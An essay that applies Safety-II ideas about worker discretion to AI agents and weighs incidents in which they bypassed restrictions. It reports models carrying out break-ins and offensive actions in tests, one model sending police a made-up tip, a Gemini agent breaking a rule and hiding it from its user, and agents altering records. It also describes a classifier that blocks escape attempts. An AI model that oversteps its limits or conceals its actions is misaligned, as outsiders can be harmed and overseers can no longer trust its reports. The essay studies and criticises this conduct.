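Under Safety-II, managers should presume that a worker who departs from a rule is probably competent and had a sensible reason. The best case for treating AI agents the same way comes from the most serious incidents, the four break-ins, in which Claude had received false information about where it was. A firefighter who breaks down a door during a training exercise is not a burglar if the instructor gave the wrong address. Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to conceal what they had done.

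A workaround can also be a sign that a restriction is badly designed or, as with the Dutch patients who had no wristbands to scan, that equipment is missing. If agents keep getting around a limit on fetching web pages in order to read pages they are allowed to read, engineers should examine the limit before blaming the agents. Users also want agents to overcome obstacles, and an agent that gave up at every error message would be nearly useless. Reports of unintended actions leave out the times when the same persistence solved someone's problem.

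The false briefing only partly explains what Claude did. When Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. As with the saw operator, the trade-off looks poor even without hindsight, because the model had evidence of danger to outsiders and could gain at most a solved exercise.

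Stopping would also have done little harm, because it would only have left the testers with an unfinished test. By contrast, a nurse who waits for a second nurse may leave a patient in pain, and the mechanic who refuses to improvise delays passengers. Such consequences are much of the reason Safety-II regards adjustments as unavoidable. Agents doing paid work have more reason to continue than Claude did in the test, but they can often ask the person who assigned the task, which takes less effort than finding a second nurse.

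Workers earn the presumption of competence partly by knowing things that the rule makers don't. The French anesthetists knew which of their notes mattered on a Sunday. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no information about the homicide and made up its tip, which was not an adjustment to local conditions. The presumption also depends on being able to ask people what they did and get a reasonably honest answer. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. The agent recognized in its reasoning that it could comply with its instructions by refusing to continue, but it broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic has collected case studies of agents that altered records or concealed a change to code. Clearly dishonest behavior seems to be rare, at under 0.0002%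 of completions in the monitoring of Mythos Preview, but monitoring is most likely to miss this kind of behavior.

Both arguments have force because the presumption has two uses. It leads investigators to examine working conditions before they blame anyone, and it leads managers to leave room for discretion. The incidents support the first use for agents as well as people, because the misconfigured network and the open connection were human decisions or mistakes, and correcting them protects outsiders from every model tested there. The incidents give much less support to letting agents decide which restrictions to bypass, particularly when the result is hard to undo, as with a false tip sent to the police. A clumsy workaround in a disposable copy of some code is easier to correct.

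Anthropic has moved toward limiting discretion in its tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This comes close to meeting Leveson's conditions, since somebody learns of the problem in time to prevent a loss. The classifier will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that matters little in a test.

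Agents could gain more discretion through a record of how often they stop at restrictions, ask about them or work around them, and what happens each time. Reviewers would have to judge the results independently of the agent's own account. They would also have to start a new record after every upgrade because an agent, unlike a nurse with ten years of good work, may be running on a different model from the one that produced its record.
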